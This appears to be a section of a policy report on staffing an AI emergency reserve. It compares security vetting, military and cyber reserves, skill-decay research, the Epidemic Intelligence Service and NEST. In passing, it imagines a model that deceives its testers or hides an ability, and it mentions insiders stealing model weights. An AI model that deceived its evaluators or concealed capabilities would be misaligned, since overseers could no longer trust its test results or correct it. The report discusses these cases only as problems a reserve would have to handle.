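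Faster acceptance of clearances between agencies would help people who already hold them. DCSA approves these transfers within the Defense Department in two days or less, which suggests that long delays are avoidable. However, an agency with strict standards must then rely on another's judgement, and one agency's mistake can spread to the rest. DCSA also says that AI is shortening parts of background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The aim is for AI to make small decisions and pass the results to a person, which may not shorten the wait for a final decision.

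### Work that needs no secrets

A government can avoid much of the problem by separating the secret part of a job from the rest. In the power-grid scenario, cleared staff could keep the intelligence about the hostile state to themselves while outside experts tested a copy of the defensive AI on invented data. In December 2026, engineers could replace vulnerable cryptography without knowing how the undisclosed attacks worked. Non-citizens could do much of this work too.

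But someone with a clearance must divide up the work and check that the unclassified part reveals nothing classified, which takes time from the people who are already busiest. Outsiders may also miss the cause of a fault because the evidence they need is classified. The government still vets people for unclassified jobs. Walsh and colleagues say this may take a month or two for low-risk positions, although a preliminary decision can let people start sooner.

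In Britain, the Security Check covers regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting covers regular access to top secret material. Applicants for either need a sponsor, as in the United States, but they do not always have to be British, although some posts are open only to British nationals. They must normally have lived in the country for several years so that officials have records to check. A British reserve could therefore consider a foreign researcher who had worked in London for a long time, but someone who arrived last year would probably be limited to unclassified tasks.

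### Vetting by AI companies

An AI company must decide for itself whom to trust with access to its systems, because a government clearance does not give anyone the right to enter them. The company has to be careful, since someone who copies a model's weights even once will still have them after their account is cancelled. Internal systems may also hold research secrets and versions of a model without its usual safeguards. Bringing in many strangers quickly during an emergency would give a spy a good opportunity to get in.

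Companies can check identities, employment histories and references, and require newcomers to sign secrecy agreements. These checks can be much quicker than a clearance, but they are weaker because a company has no access to intelligence files. A company also cannot request a government clearance just to protect a commercial product, because an agency must sponsor the clearance.

Matching the checks to each person's access makes more sense. Someone who tests a model by sending it questions over the internet needs fairly little vetting, and the company can log every question. Someone who studies the model's internal workings needs more vetting, but can often submit experiments for staff to run on the company's own computers. Very few newcomers need to be able to copy the weights. Anthropic's security measures of May 2025 require two people to approve access to weights and limit how fast data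 can leave the systems that hold them, so that no newcomer or existing employee can easily steal a model alone.

These limits slow the work. If staff must run every experiment for an outsider, a mistake the outsider could have fixed in minutes may take a day to fix, and the staff have less time for their own research. A company could reduce the delay by vetting reservists in advance and preparing accounts that stay switched off until the reservists are called up. It would still have to decide beforehand what to do after a theft by an insider, because that is when it would most want outside help and have the most reason to distrust anyone new.

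## Military reserves and how fast unused skills fade

Even an expert with a security clearance is no help if they don't show up or have forgotten how to do the job. Military reserves are an obvious model for an AI reserve because armed forces have dealt with both problems for generations. But military reserves rely on laws and institutions that a pool of civilian volunteers would lack.

### Why military reservists come when called

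The US reserve forces are the armed services' federal reserves and the National Guard, whose members also serve state governors in emergencies such as floods and some cyberattacks. Reservists have a legal duty to serve. The president can order up to one million of them to duty in a national emergency, or up to 200,000 for smaller operations, according to HonestMOS's *The IRR*, a guide for veterans.

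Reservists are also paid to train. Army reservists traditionally train for 39 days a year, according to RAND's *Soldier preferences and retention effects of changes in Army Reserve training requirements*. Hagman and Phelps (1999) calculated in *Research Pays Off for the Reserve Component* that this is less than a sixth of the training time of full-time soldiers. Most reservists train in a fixed unit, with the commander and equipment they would have in a war, so they already know who gives the orders when it starts. Federal law generally requires their civilian employers to take them back after their service.

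A civilian expert pool would look more like the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR), whose members have no unit and rarely train. Recruits commit to eight years in total, and those who leave sooner spend the rest in the IRR. The military never recalls most of them, according to Military Times' *Bringing the Individual Ready Reserve into the total force* (2015).

The Army neglected the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) for years. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Personnel Problems May Hamper Army's Individual Ready Reserve in Wartime* (1983) that the Army lacked current addresses for many members and had no scientific basis for its estimate of how many would report for duty. GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve* (1990) found that most of the soldiers had received no mobilisation training in the 1987 and 1988 fiscal years. The Defense Department updated its IRR rules in 2026, a few months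 after Congress ordered a mass mobilisation exercise. Steve Minyard of the Reserve Organization of America told Task & Purpose that the military used to take no interest in members' skills.

Steinberg (1991), in *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up*, analysed questionnaires from 3,051 soldiers recalled for the 1991 Gulf War, only 5% of whom were volunteers. They were at an Army processing centre, about to deploy, roughly 7 to 30 days after getting their notices. Of the group, 61% had felt negative about the call-up and 60% expected to lose income. Many complained about long lines and missing records. The law required them to serve anyway, whereas members of a civilian pool could have refused.

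In Steinberg's study, soldiers who expected to lose income had no more negative attitudes than the rest, but those who had liked their Army jobs had more positive ones. This suggests that a volunteer reserve should give its members interesting work between emergencies, though Steinberg did not measure whether soldiers reported for duty.

| | Reservist in a unit | IRR member | Civilian expert pool |
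|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to come | Yes | Yes | No, unless members accept one |
| Training each year | About 39 days | Little or none | Whatever organisers can arrange |
| Fixed unit and equipment | Yes | No | Usually no |
| Right to return to civilian job | Yes | Yes | Only if Congress grants it |

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. Three more joined in June 2026: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group.

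The members advise senior officers part-time. Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025) describes a four-week initial course followed by one weekend a month, without a local unit. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* gives a minimum of 112 hours a year, some of which they can do remotely. That is 14 eight-hour days, or about a third of an ordinary reservist's training.

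In its first year the group worked on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, autonomous systems and defences against drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that members also spent time with units and helped work out how to place software developers in them. The Army has published few details of the results. The projects are also long-term, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the same people could help in an emergency.

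Critics mainly object to conflicts of interest. Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that the officers would not have to withdraw from their companies' business with the Pentagon. Nearly all of its roughly two dozen sources criticised how the Army introduced the unit, though they strongly supported bringing in technical talent. A watchdog group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, has urged the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

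The Army now says members must stay out of any matter that affects their finances. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that members disclose their holdings and lawyers review each task. Miller told DefenseScoop that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes in his reserve role but had been very helpful on "talent management". The safeguard may well be necessary, but it prevents the Army from using one of its best-known AI executives on AI programmes.

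The unit does have an advantage over hurried wartime appointments. Defending it for the Army, Dave Butler said the military used to commission such experts during wars and was now doing so beforehand, according to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*. The Army has cut the time it takes to bring in a specialist officer from more than 18 months to about six, but six months is still too long to wait once a crisis has begun.

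The Navy announced a similar Innovation Unit in June 2026. It matches 15 existing reservists who work at Silicon Valley companies with 10 founders and chief executives from outside the Navy, as Harper (2026) reported in *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*. About 300 people applied for the 10 places, but the unit was still starting up in November, so it is too early to tell what its members can do. Pairing newcomers with people who already know the Navy should help them become useful sooner. The Army is looking for reserve officers with three to five years of experience in AI, robotics or networks, who would probably be more useful than executives for hands-on work in a crisis.

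### When two employers need the same person

Of the Gulf War soldiers in Steinberg's survey, 89% had civilian jobs when they received their call-up notices. When the military calls up a police officer for a war abroad, the police department loses an officer, but it doesn't need that officer to respond to the war. If the National Guard calls up the same officer for a flood at home, the department needs them for the flood too. The call-up moves the officer from one part of the response to another, so the state gains little unless the Guard needs them more.

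The civilian work that keeps reserve medics ready also makes them hard to spare. In Army research that Hagman and Phelps summarise, recalled field medics regained their skills more easily if they did similar work in civilian life. Hospitals would also miss these medics most in an epidemic. The same problem arises with an engineer who keeps the power grid running and belongs to a reserve that defends it.

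The US military screens reservists in advance as one way to avoid counting on people who will be needed in their civilian jobs. Federal agencies identify posts that nobody can leave during a mobilisation, and the military removes the people in those posts from the Ready Reserve, the pool it calls on first. Private employers, hospitals and police departments can ask it to do the same for their key staff. These removals make the Ready Reserve smaller.

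An AI reserve would lose many of its strongest members if it followed that rule strictly. Cloudflare, for example, carries traffic between websites and their visitors, so it has a lot of encryption to replace after the December 2026 findings. The Army might want Knecht's advice on its own encryption just when Cloudflare needs its technology chief. A sensible compromise would be to ask each employer which staff it could release in which kind of crisis, and count the others as unavailable.

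### How fast skills fade

People who do turn up may have forgotten some of what they learned. Psychologists use the term "skill decay" for the loss of a trained skill during a period without use. They often measure it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people tested before and after a period without practice. Performance hardly changed within a day but fell by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. Only about four of the 189 results covered more than a year, and half covered a week or less.

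Two later reviews report more moderate findings. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covered workplace training and found a smaller average loss, with no clear linear relationship between loss and time. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) drew on far more studies but included only skills that involve physical movement.

| Review | Evidence | Main estimate |
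|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues | 189 results | 1.4 standard deviations lost after more than a year |
| Workplace training review | 111 results | 0.38 standard deviations lost on average |
| 2025 review | 1,344 results | Half of the gain in accuracy lost after about 6.5 months, and half of the gain in speed after 13 |

Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found average losses of 1.15 standard deviations for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical tasks. Repetition may explain part of the gap. Someone steering a vehicle makes hundreds of small corrections in one session, while someone looking for a fault may make only a few decisions. Among physical tasks in workplace training, people lost more on fixed sequences of steps than on continuous tasks such as tracking a target.

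Understanding a procedure helps people remember it. Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, cite earlier research in which soldiers who understood how a communications network worked were better at remembering how to operate it. They also cite evidence that people retain classroom knowledge well for several years.

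Most AI safety work is mental, so the skills it needs may fade faster than the rates in the 2025 review. But a researcher who runs experiments every week in an ordinary job keeps that skill in practice. They would forget the things they do only as a reservist, such as how to log in to an agency's system, where to record a finding and who can approve a test. A written checklist can replace much of that memory, but not the judgement needed to tell whether a model is hiding an ability or has failed a badly designed test.

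### What a refresher course restores

During the Gulf War, the Army asked its behavioural research institute to find out how much the recalled IRR soldiers had forgotten. Wisher, Sabol and colleagues (1991) studied a sample of the roughly 20,000 soldiers called up, using performance tests, questionnaires and personnel records. Skills faded fastest soon after soldiers left the Army, which is the usual pattern. Soldiers who had scored higher on earlier tests of aptitude and job skills lost less.

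To see how quickly people could relearn, the researchers then tested 126 volunteers in 1993, mostly combat engineers, who had been away from active duty for seven months to more than ten years. The engineers took a knowledge test before and after a five-day refresher course, and also performed the tasks.

After the course, 75% of the engineers who had served a full tour of duty reached the passing score of 70%, compared with 53% of those who had only done initial training. Aptitude mattered more, with 93% of the engineers with above-average aptitude scores passing, compared with 47% of the others. Time away had no consistent effect on first test scores or on how much the engineers improved.

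This last result seems to conflict with the reviews, which found greater losses over longer periods. One possible reason is that even the most recent leavers had been away for seven months, by which time most of the early loss would already have happened. The soldiers were also volunteers, and Wisher and colleagues warn against applying the findings beyond the procedural skills they tested. The Army found that helicopter pilots who had been away longer did need more flying hours to regain their skills. Studying at home beforehand significantly cut their training time on site.

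The results suggest that an AI reserve should recruit people with deep experience, even if some of it is a few years old, over people who have recently taken a short course. They also suggest that experienced members might need only days to relearn a procedure they once knew well. The Army's plans in the early 1990s allowed about two weeks of retraining for soldiers who had recently left, about four weeks for others, and several months for those learning a new speciality. An AI researcher who had never worked with the host agency would be closest to the last group.

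### When good memory is not enough

Reservists, including military ones, can remember everything they learned and still be wrong because the world has changed. In 1987 the Army reported on a computer-based course that taught reserve mechanics to repair tanks. The course worked, but new tanks later made its lessons obsolete.

Knowledge of AI models can go out of date within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced *ARC-AGI-3* in March, a reasoning test that humans could solve completely, the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A reservist who had learned in March that models could not do this kind of reasoning might have left out an important safety test in November.

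Forgetting and outdated knowledge need different remedies. Repeating the March course would help a reservist who had forgotten it, but it would also reinforce any outdated beliefs. A reservist with outdated knowledge needs a briefing on what has changed and some time with the newest models. General skills, such as designing a fair experiment or reading an error log, should stay useful for much longer than a list of what models can't do.

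The two problems also affect different people. Engineers at a leading AI company see new models before almost anyone else but may never have used a government system. Retired officials know how an agency makes decisions but may not have tested a model in two years.

### A training schedule for AI reservists

The Institute for Law & AI suggests two exercises a year, which would leave about six months between sessions. At the rate found in the 2025 review, people would lose nearly half of their gain in accuracy over that time, compared with about a quarter over three months. The figures come from physical tasks, so they are only a rough guide, but they are a reason to prefer short, frequent sessions.

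A reasonable schedule might begin with two weeks of training at the host agency. After that, members could spend one day every three months practising on the agency's systems, three days a year in a joint exercise, and another three days a year on briefings and tests when important new models appear. That makes ten days a year, about a quarter of what Army reservists do. Members would also take a short refresher course when called up. A permanent staff member would have to keep the course and checklists up to date.

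Training 100 reservists for ten days a year takes 1,000 person-days. Suppose this cuts the ramp-up time in the earlier example from 30 days to 15. The 60 people who turn up would then supply 900 more useful person-days in a crisis, so the training would use more days than it saved even if there were a crisis every year. It makes sense only if a day of skilled work in a crisis is worth considerably more than an ordinary one.

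Organisers could reduce training time by training reservists only in the skills they lack. If 40 of the 100 reservists already work with the newest models every day, they could skip the three days of model briefings, which would save 120 person-days a year. They would still need practice on the agency's systems, which their ordinary jobs would not provide. Some public health and nuclear emergency teams avoid part of this problem by giving their members related work between emergencies.

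## Cyber reserves

Cyber reserves send security specialists to help organisations under attack by hackers. They are probably the closest existing model for an AI reserve, because most members have ordinary technology jobs and must quickly understand another organisation's computer systems.

### Five designs

The table compares five designs, with two US states representing the volunteer corps and Minnesota representing the National Guard.

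| Reserve | Size | Legal basis | Who can send it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit | Part of a league of about 18,000 | Defence League Act, 2013 | State cyber agency, through a wider reserve | Exercises within the league |
| Britain's Joint Cyber Reserve Force | Secret | Military reserve service | Armed forces | 19–27 days of service a year |
| Michigan volunteers | 99 at the time of a state audit | State law of 2017 | State technology department | At least 10 days a year |
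| Ohio volunteers | About 40 in its early years | State law of 2020 | Governor | Courses run with the Guard |
| Minnesota National Guard | About 50 | Governor's emergency order | Governor | 7 months to 2 years |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Private firms under contract | Cyber Solidarity Act | EU cyber agency, at a government's request | Left to the firms |

Estonia's unit belongs to the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer organisation, and many members who live abroad take part online. The state cyber agency, RIA, combines the unit's experts with its own staff and those of other government IT agencies in a national cyber reserve. The reserve is for incidents that severely disrupt a critical service when the affected organisation can't cope alone, according to RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia 2025* (2025). RIA also runs shared systems that much of the Estonian state relies on, such as login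 services, so some reserve members already know some of the systems they would have to repair.

Britain's cyber reservists need a high-level security clearance and ten years' residence, according to the government's recruitment page, *Joint Cyber Reserve Force*. The government announced the force in 2013, but the date for full operation was pushed back to April 2017, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint Cyber Reserve*. The government has refused to say how many posts the force has, so outsiders can hardly judge whether it is large enough.

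The EU reserve is made up of security companies rather than individual reservists. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, hires them in advance, much as a company might put AI experts on retainer. The European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) gives the budget as €36 million, or about €12 million a year over the planned term from 2025 to 2027. ENISA can convert prepaid days that aren't used to respond to attacks into preventive work, according to its *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. In June 2026, Ukraine gained the right to call on the reserve.

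Volunteers cost much less in pay, but they still give up their time for training and meetings, whether or not anyone calls them.

### Seventeen days in St. Paul

In July 2025, hackers attacked St. Paul, Minnesota's capital, with ransomware. The state's National Guard cyber team had never responded to an attack in Minnesota in its eight years of existence. The timeline below comes mainly from the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025).

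| Date | National Guard | City staff and others |
|---|---|---|
| 25–28 July | Hears that the city may need help | Detect the intrusion, hire a private response firm, shut down the network |
| 29–31 July | Governor orders the mission and the first members arrive | Declare an emergency, check email systems, set up temporary phone lines |
| 1–9 August | Helps install security software on city devices and reconnect police cars to dispatch data | Run the payroll, plan a mass password reset |
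| 10–13 August | Helps employees reset passwords and scan devices | Verify identities, keep services staffed, handle a data leak |
| 14 August | Leaves | Take over the Guard's remaining work |

The team's coordinator, Brian Morgan, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that it was in the city within a few hours of the formal request (*Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?*, 2025). But it arrived four days after the city first detected the intrusion and three days after the city hired the private firm. Thirteen members were there on the second day. Nine more arrived on 4 August, and 34 served in total.

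The Guard members began installing security software on the city's devices three days after the first of them arrived. The earlier example of a 100-person AI reserve assumed that newcomers would need 30 days to become useful. One reason for the faster start is that the job was fairly standard. Software that monitors a computer for suspicious behaviour works in much the same way in a city office as in a bank, and the Guard members had long used such software in their civilian jobs.

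Minnesota had also prepared by setting up a small coordination office in 2023, and Morgan already knew whom to send, as he explained in Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025). He had the phone numbers of everyone who came from the state and federal agencies. By January 2026 the office kept laptops, forensic software and mobile internet equipment ready for the teams, according to the Minnesota National Guard's *Cyber Coordination Cell* (2026).

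The Guard mainly supplied extra skilled workers. The private firm led the technical investigation of the attack, and the FBI led the criminal one. City managers decided which services to restore first, and their own staff kept those services going. More than 3,000 employees had to reset their passwords and have their devices checked in person. A city would be unlikely to keep permanent staff for such a large, urgent job.

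On 22 October, almost ten weeks after the Guard left, the city had restored only 75% of its systems. City officials say the Guard sped up the recovery, but they haven't estimated how much time it saved.

States have since called on the Guard after other cyberattacks. In 2026 the Minnesota Guard sent 15 experts to Winona County, whose emergency manager said they helped the county work faster and in more depth, according to CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack*. In October, Nebraska's governor authorised a Guard team to help the city of North Platte and the surrounding county after an attack disrupted their phones and closed county offices. Topping (2026) reports in *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* that officials had already disconnected the software involved.

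### Why some volunteers were rarely called

Michigan started its volunteer corps in 2013 and planned ten regional teams of five. Three years after the volunteers went on standby, the state had not deployed them, although smaller breaches were common, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fighting Cyberattacks With Volunteers* (2017). This was partly because the volunteers could at first respond only to a declared cyber emergency, which excluded most attacks a town or school might face.

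Michigan widened the corps's role in 2016 and gave it a new legal basis the following year. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017), an affected organisation can ask the state for help without waiting for the governor to declare an emergency. The state then decides whether to send anyone, and a volunteer may refuse for any reason, so in practice the corps is a standby roster. An analysis republished by Communications Today found that the corps had still not been deployed after the new law.

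Ohio's volunteers were also hard to deploy, because only the governor could activate them. GCN (2022) reported that they had carried out two missions by June 2022 and that the program had trouble recruiting in less populated areas. A governor can give approval quickly, as happened for St. Paul and North Platte, but officials may be reluctant to ask for it over a small breach.

Liability is another obstacle. A volunteer trying to remove an intruder could accidentally delete a hospital's records or shut down a water company's computers. Michigan protects its volunteers from lawsuits, which removes one reason not to volunteer. However, the protection could make an organisation less willing to invite them, since it might have to pay for any mistake itself.

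An organisation that has just been hacked also has to trust the volunteers it lets into its network. Michigan's law requires background checks and confidentiality agreements, but the state's auditor general found that 35 of the 99 volunteers had not had the checks, according to Corp! Magazine. Two volunteers failed their checks and lost their status.

Even trusted volunteers would be unfamiliar with the systems. The U.S. Army's *New York Guard's Cyber team strengthens online battle skills* describes an exercise in which a Guard team spent two days planning its response, then helped the threatened company's technicians make the changes. An organisation with one overworked technician might therefore struggle to use a team of five, and might prefer a security firm that already knows its network.

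It is harder to tell how often officials didn't know help existed. Minnesota's coordination office seems to consider this a problem, since it teaches local governments when and how to ask for the Guard. It had more than 200 meetings and other contacts with partners in 2024 and 2025. The team's first mission in the state came during that period. Outreach may have helped bring it about, but the attack was also unusually serious.

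Ohio has since found more uses for its volunteers. Eleven of them completed training in October 2021 to check local governments' security before an attack (Beougher, 2021, *Ohio Cyber Reserve members train to assist with cybersecurity issues*). In 2025, a joint team of Guard members and volunteers removed a threat from a local organisation's network and saved it from paying a $4 million ransom, according to DVIDS's *Ohio National Guard*. Preventive visits also let volunteers learn a town's systems and meet its staff before an emergency.

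### The federal Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve

The US Congress has considered a national version for years. In 2020 a commission on public service proposed a trial reserve of former government cyber staff, whom an agency could compel to return to full-time work. It would be open to former employees of the Department of Homeland Security or the NSA, according to ASCF's *Commission suggests creating reserve force of civilian cybersecurity experts*. Representative Chrissy Houlahan argued that such a reserve would give agencies people with the right skills, clearances and knowledge of particular systems, MeriTalk reported. Former staff would have a large advantage over newcomers, at least until their clearances lapsed or the systems changed.

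The House Armed Services Committee wanted more study and declined to add the trial to its defence bill that year. Congress then asked the Defense Department for a study, but the department did not produce one. Lawmakers ordered it to hire an outside research organisation to assess whether a civilian reserve was feasible and advisable, Federal News Network reported. They also restricted funds for the department's principal cyber adviser until the report arrived. Congress envisaged call-ups of up to 365 days, compared with the 17 days in St. Paul.

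A bill to create a trial reserve cleared a Senate committee in July 2021. The full Senate took it up on 20 December 2022, with days left in the session, and it did not become law. In 2023 senators tried again with two bills, one for the cybersecurity agency CISA and one for the Army. The CISA version would have started with another study. The agency would have had a year to present a plan, and Congress's auditors would have evaluated the trial within three years of its creation, according to *Senate Report 118-96*.

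Senators Jacky Rosen and Marsha Blackburn also submitted the trial as an amendment to the next year's defence bill in July 2023. In the defence act for 2026, Congress asked how to organise and train military reservists for cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Those reservists already have a legal duty to serve, so deciding how to organise and train them is easier than deciding whether to create a new civilian force.

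One argument against a civilian reserve is that it counts the same people twice, because calling them up would take them away from other critical systems. The United States had more than 500,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs when the commission made its proposal, so many former federal experts were probably already defending banks, hospitals or power companies.

St. Paul had a small version of this problem. The city's security chief, Stefanie Horvath, belonged to the Guard's cyber unit but stayed in her city job during the attack. That was surely sensible, since she knew the city's network better than anyone else the Guard could send.

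### Applying this to AI incidents

An AI reserve would have fewer system owners to deal with than an ordinary cybersecurity reserve. Michigan's volunteers might have to help any of hundreds of towns, schools and companies, while only a few companies build frontier models. A reserve could hold exercises with each of them, agree in advance who pays for mistakes, and decide which systems its members may enter. It could also name a contact at each company, as Morgan did with the agencies in Minnesota.

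But those owners have more power to refuse help. The Guard went to St. Paul because the mayor asked for it, and Michigan's volunteers also need a request. An AI company that wanted to hide a serious failure or protect its research secrets might never ask. A government that wants its reserve to investigate an unwilling company needs legal powers of inspection as well as experts.

The rules for calling the Guard would also fit AI companies badly. Minnesota treats the Guard as a last resort, available only when commercial help is not and the loss of a public service threatens health, safety or welfare. A city on a fixed budget can meet the first condition fairly easily, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can usually pay for a security firm. Contracts like the EU's would avoid the last-resort test, though the contracted firms would need people who can examine AI models as well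 as networks.

How quickly cyber reservists could help also depends on the type of work. After a theft of model weights, they could replace passwords and check thousands of devices, much as they did in St. Paul, while the company's engineers investigated how the thieves got in. Finding out why a model has started to deceive its testers is less standard work, and outsiders would probably need longer to learn the company's tools.

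Existing cyber reserves may be most useful outside the AI companies, where AI-enabled attacks would hit cities, hospitals and utilities. But the reserves are small. The St. Paul mission used 34 people, about two-thirds of the roughly 50 that Minnesota had a few months later. The federal government can also call these people away, as it did when it mobilised 35 soldiers from the Minnesota team and sent them to Maryland, according to Security Magazine. If AI let criminals attack ten Minnesota cities in one week, most of those cities would have to rely on their own staff and whatever private help they could still hire.

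## The Epidemic Intelligence Service and nuclear emergency teams

Michigan's cyber volunteers went years without a deployment. Two older US programmes avoid this by giving their members related work between emergencies. The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) trains disease investigators on ordinary outbreaks, and the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) uses its experts to identify stray radioactive material and check large public events for threats.

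### Learning on ordinary outbreaks

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, started the EIS in 1951, after the Korean War raised fears of biological attack. The first class had 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer, according to CDC's *Timeline*. Their chief, Alexander Langmuir, wrote in 1952 that they would be essential in such an attack and would study the spread of infectious disease in peacetime, as EBSCO's *Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS)* recounts.

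In 1955, EIS officers led the effort to trace 260 polio cases to unsafe vaccines from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories. A biological attack would also require investigators to trace scattered illnesses to a common source.

The Epidemic Intelligence Service programme lasts two years and takes people who already have a profession, mostly physicians and scientists with doctorates. *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (Winquist and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Officers first take a course of about four weeks on investigating outbreaks, monitoring disease, communicating with the public and responding to emergencies. They then work at CDC or in a state or local health department under experienced supervisors, many of whom are former officers. Officers must take part in a field investigation, evaluate a disease-monitoring system, analyse data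 and present their own research.

When a state wants help with an outbreak, its health department normally invites CDC, which can then send officers to work alongside local staff. New officers can contribute after about a month, but they still need supervision, so they take longer than the training course to become fully effective.

The EIS has typically taken 70 to 90 officers a year and has trained more than 3,000, according to *Applied Epidemiology Training Programs*. Two classes serve at once, so there are 140 to 180 officers at any time, or roughly three for each state. EIS officers worked on both Ebola and COVID-19, but there were too few of them to staff a national pandemic response, and health departments also needed volunteers and temporary workers.

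### Where the graduates go

More than 85% of graduates from recent EIS classes went straight into work related to public health. A study by So and colleagues also looked at who had held five kinds of senior public health job, mostly between 2000 and 2016. Former EIS officers made up 185 of the 353 people in these jobs, including 35% of state epidemiologists and 90% of the CDC field officers who help health departments prepare for emergencies. In a crisis, many of the people in charge have therefore had the same training.

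The researchers, most of whom worked at CDC, counted the graduates among the leaders, so their results don't show how many of the 3,000 still work in public health or could leave their jobs to help elsewhere. Many countries run similar programmes, and *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* estimates that about 80% of their recent graduates stay with the national health ministry or its equivalent. Most of these people can respond to an outbreak in their own area without being called up. Counting them as reserves for other places as well would often count the same people twice.

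The EIS also needs enough experienced CDC staff to teach newcomers. By 2026, CDC had lost about 30% of its employees, according to a union-backed analysis reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. In October, CDC leaders told staff that a hiring plan was nearly ready (Heckman, 2026, *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*), but employees had been hearing similar messages since March. Officers would learn less if their supervisors left or had to cover for missing colleagues, even if the EIS kept every training place.

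### Nuclear responders with day jobs

In 1974 someone threatened to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless they received $200,000. Scientists from the weapons laboratories rushed to an airbase near the city, but missed flights and faulty equipment stopped them from getting any further, according to WGCU's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024). The threat was a hoax. The government had the right experts but no practised way of getting them to Boston with working equipment, and it created NEST, its nuclear emergency team, later that year.

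NEST belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons. It combines more than 20 programmes, and many of its experts are volunteers or have another job (NNSA, 2024). Others are full-time professionals, including the most highly trained search teams. *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted about 950 scientists, engineers and technicians and put the emergency response budget at about $90 million for the 2005 fiscal year.

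One of the programmes, the Radiological Assistance Program, had about 305 members in 2024. They usually travel in teams of eight. A team must be ready to leave within two hours of a call during working hours and within four hours at other times, according to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024).

NEST can move this fast because the Department of Energy settles most questions in advance. The department's August 2026 order, *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities*, requires each participating laboratory to choose and train responders and be able to alert them at any hour. Responders need medical approval and, if they might handle classified information, the right security clearance. Those who might go abroad must keep their passports and vaccinations up to date.

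The order also gives the laboratories reasons to cooperate. Managers should credit NEST work in performance reviews, and an accident during a NEST operation should not count against a laboratory's safety record. The NEST director commands responders from the time they leave their home site until they return. If lives are at stake, the director can deviate from the department's rules immediately and explain the decision in writing within 24 hours.

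NEST members get plenty of practice. NEST's head told NPR that about once a week, it either sends a team to an unexplained event or gets a question from local responders. One team investigated a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park and found that a person with a medical isotope in their body had urinated there. The incident was harmless, but the team still had to travel, take measurements and work with the local police, as it would in a serious case.

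Search teams carried out about 30 missions in the 2005 fiscal year, mostly at big public events such as the Super Bowl. In the summer of 2026, NEST covered 11 World Cup host cities, often while supporting other events, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026). The dates and places of these events are known in advance, so organisers can use them to practise without waiting for a threat.

NEST can also use people with very little training. GAO reported that up to 16 local police officers or firefighters could learn basic search techniques in less than an hour. Searchers can send their readings over a secure line to laboratory scientists, who decide whether a source is dangerous. A few experts can therefore support a large search without going to the scene.

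### Missing aircraft and pilots

Audits have found weaknesses in NEST's transport. On at least 29 days between October 2000 and October 2002, none of the three main aircraft was available to carry a bomb-response team, and officials had no formal backup plan. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Ability to Meet the Aircraft Requirements* (2003) found that the fastest plane, bought mainly for emergencies, was often too far away on other business to return in time. An official replied that the department could not justify leaving such a plane idle. That is a fair point, but it means that officials were relying on the same plane for both emergencies and other business.

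The same office later examined pilot staffing in *Allegations of Flight Concerns at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Remote Sensing* (2025). In April 2024, NEST's airbase near Washington was due to be one pilot short, so two colleagues flew to Tennessee on a training flight to fetch a part-time pilot. The readiness dashboard stayed green throughout, although one of the officials involved assumed it had turned red. Another official explained that it would turn red only if the other base, in Nevada, was short of pilots too. Nevada did have pilots available, but relying on them would have meant a longer flight and less ability to handle two emergencies at once.

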